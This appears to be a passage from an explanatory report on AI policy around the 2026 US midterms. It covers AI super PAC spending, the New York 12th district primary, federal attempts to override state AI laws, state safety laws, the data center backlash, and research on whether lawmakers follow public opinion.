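Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, and each has donors whose businesses the rules would affect.

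AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, Stan reports, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The most expensive race was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together, the two groups spent about 29% of the $79 million on this race.

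Bores came second. Leading the Future defeated a legislator who wrote an AI law, which may make others hesitate to write one. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the primary wasn't a vote against regulation. The result was also poor for Public First, whose candidate lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much.

Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million (Newsweek reports $4.5 million), in support of Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". If all the money for Graham was general-election spending, it was nearly half of the network's total for the autumn.

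Leading the Future is known to have spent at least $18 million, and Public First at least $15 million. Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing at its launch in August 2025 and had just over $20 million left at the end. The difference of roughly $80 million can't all have gone to these races, because all AI super PACs together spent only $79 million on them, including about $15 million that Public First spent for Bores.

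A super PAC can claim a high success rate even after a bad election if it backs enough candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto and AI super PACs won every race in which their candidate was the favorite, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Her detailed figures are for Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network. It won all 74 races in which it backed a favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and a spokesman put its overall success rate at roughly 92%. A similar overall rate from either AI network would be equally poor evidence of success in competitive races.

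In the closest races, most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the tally includes Republicans on both sides of the spending fight, so it probably reflects how badly the party did that night more than voters' views on AI.

The result of the Nebraska Senate race doesn't show what voters there think of AI regulation. Public First had planned to advertise for the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts, because of his work on AI policy. Tech Oversight records that Democrats or their allies attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta. Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his independent opponent, and Ricketts won.

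The results do show that money didn't overcome voters' hostility in the races where it might have mattered most. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also concluded that groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. One Democratic advertisement in North Carolina even attacked a Republican because an AI super PAC supported her.

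### Congress and the states

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. They first put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. TheBlaze's *Big Tech’s AI boom hits voters hard and Democrats pounce* describes how House Majority Leader Steve Scalise then tried, with Trump's support, to attach the ban to the annual defense bill. Congress passed the defense bill in December without it.

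Trump turned to an executive order that month. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to do it. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that called on Congress to override state AI laws it considered burdensome. The White House favored protections for children and opposed creating a new federal agency to regulate AI, although 74% of voters in a Harvard poll later that year supported a bipartisan one.

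States had meanwhile passed laws of their own:

- California's law of September 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.
- New York's RAISE Act, the law that Bores co-wrote, has similar requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order.
- Texas, with a Republican legislature and governor, banned certain harmful uses in 2025, such as AI built to encourage people to hurt themselves.
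- Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

All of these decisions came before Verasight's interviews in March 2026, so its poll can't have influenced them. Earlier polls might have, since majorities for regulation go back several years. The most popular proposal in Verasight's June survey was to make companies publish their safety tests, and the California and New York laws resemble it. Colorado's delay shows that a legislature can also postpone a law when companies complain about the cost of compliance.

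The clearest policy shift since the poll has been on data centers. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announced plans to restrict their development. He said his position had evolved as he listened to constituents near the construction sites (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Abbott also grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to Mills. Shapiro won re-election and Abbott lost.

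The governors acted soon after public opinion on data centers shifted. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the public was evenly split on them in September 2025. Within a year, polls found clear majorities against them. Majorities had supported AI regulation for much longer, but federal law had changed much less.

### What the new Congress may do

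Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. As of early December, their incentive to act on AI was clearer than what they planned to do. The University of Massachusetts researchers argue in Talking Points Memo that public concern about data centers gives Democrats an electoral reason to put AI regulation on their agenda. Tech Oversight warned before the vote that returning to a light-touch approach would betray the party's campaign promises.

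Andrew Mamo, who advises an organization that recruits Democratic candidates, said at the Newsweek webinar that he didn't think there was yet "a robust policy response" to workers' fears about AI. He also warned against treating local opposition to data centers as a national mandate to ban them. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, wanted rules making companies liable for their products and a dedicated agency to evaluate AI systems before release. Persily suggested testing AI systems before release and reporting incidents.

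Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A Senate minority can also block most legislation under current rules. A federal AI law in the next two years would therefore need either many Republican votes or Trump's signature, and his framework makes overriding state laws a priority. Democrats may have to decide whether to trade stricter state rules for weaker national ones.

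### Whether lawmakers followed the polls

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. When about 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only around 43% of the time. They counted a change only if the government made it within four years of the survey, so by their standard it is too early to say that Congress has ignored the 2026 polls.

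Gilens and Page also found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the views of affluent people and organized interest groups. Critics dispute how much this matters. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien note that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals Gilens and Page studied, so ordinary people usually got what they wanted when the rich did. On AI, the more relevant opponents are probably companies with a direct stake in the rules, and those companies are divided, as the two super PAC networks show.

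State laws don't reliably match public opinion either. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with law on 39 policies. They found that state policy responded to opinion but agreed with the majority only about half the time. Policy matched opinion better on more prominent issues.

The record on AI policy fits this research fairly well. Politicians changed course fastest on data centers, where residents turned up at meetings, gathered signatures and voted on the question themselves. Safety rules for AI models have wide support but decide few votes. A handful of states acted on them, but Congress didn't pass the testing requirements that most voters say they want.

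Congress refused to block state AI laws, and most voters also opposed blocking them when pollsters asked directly. Public opinion may not explain the 99 to 1 Senate vote, though, because governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the ban, and senators had their own reasons to protect their states' powers. Rejecting the ban was also easier than passing a new federal safety law, which needs a majority to agree on its details and a president willing to sign it.
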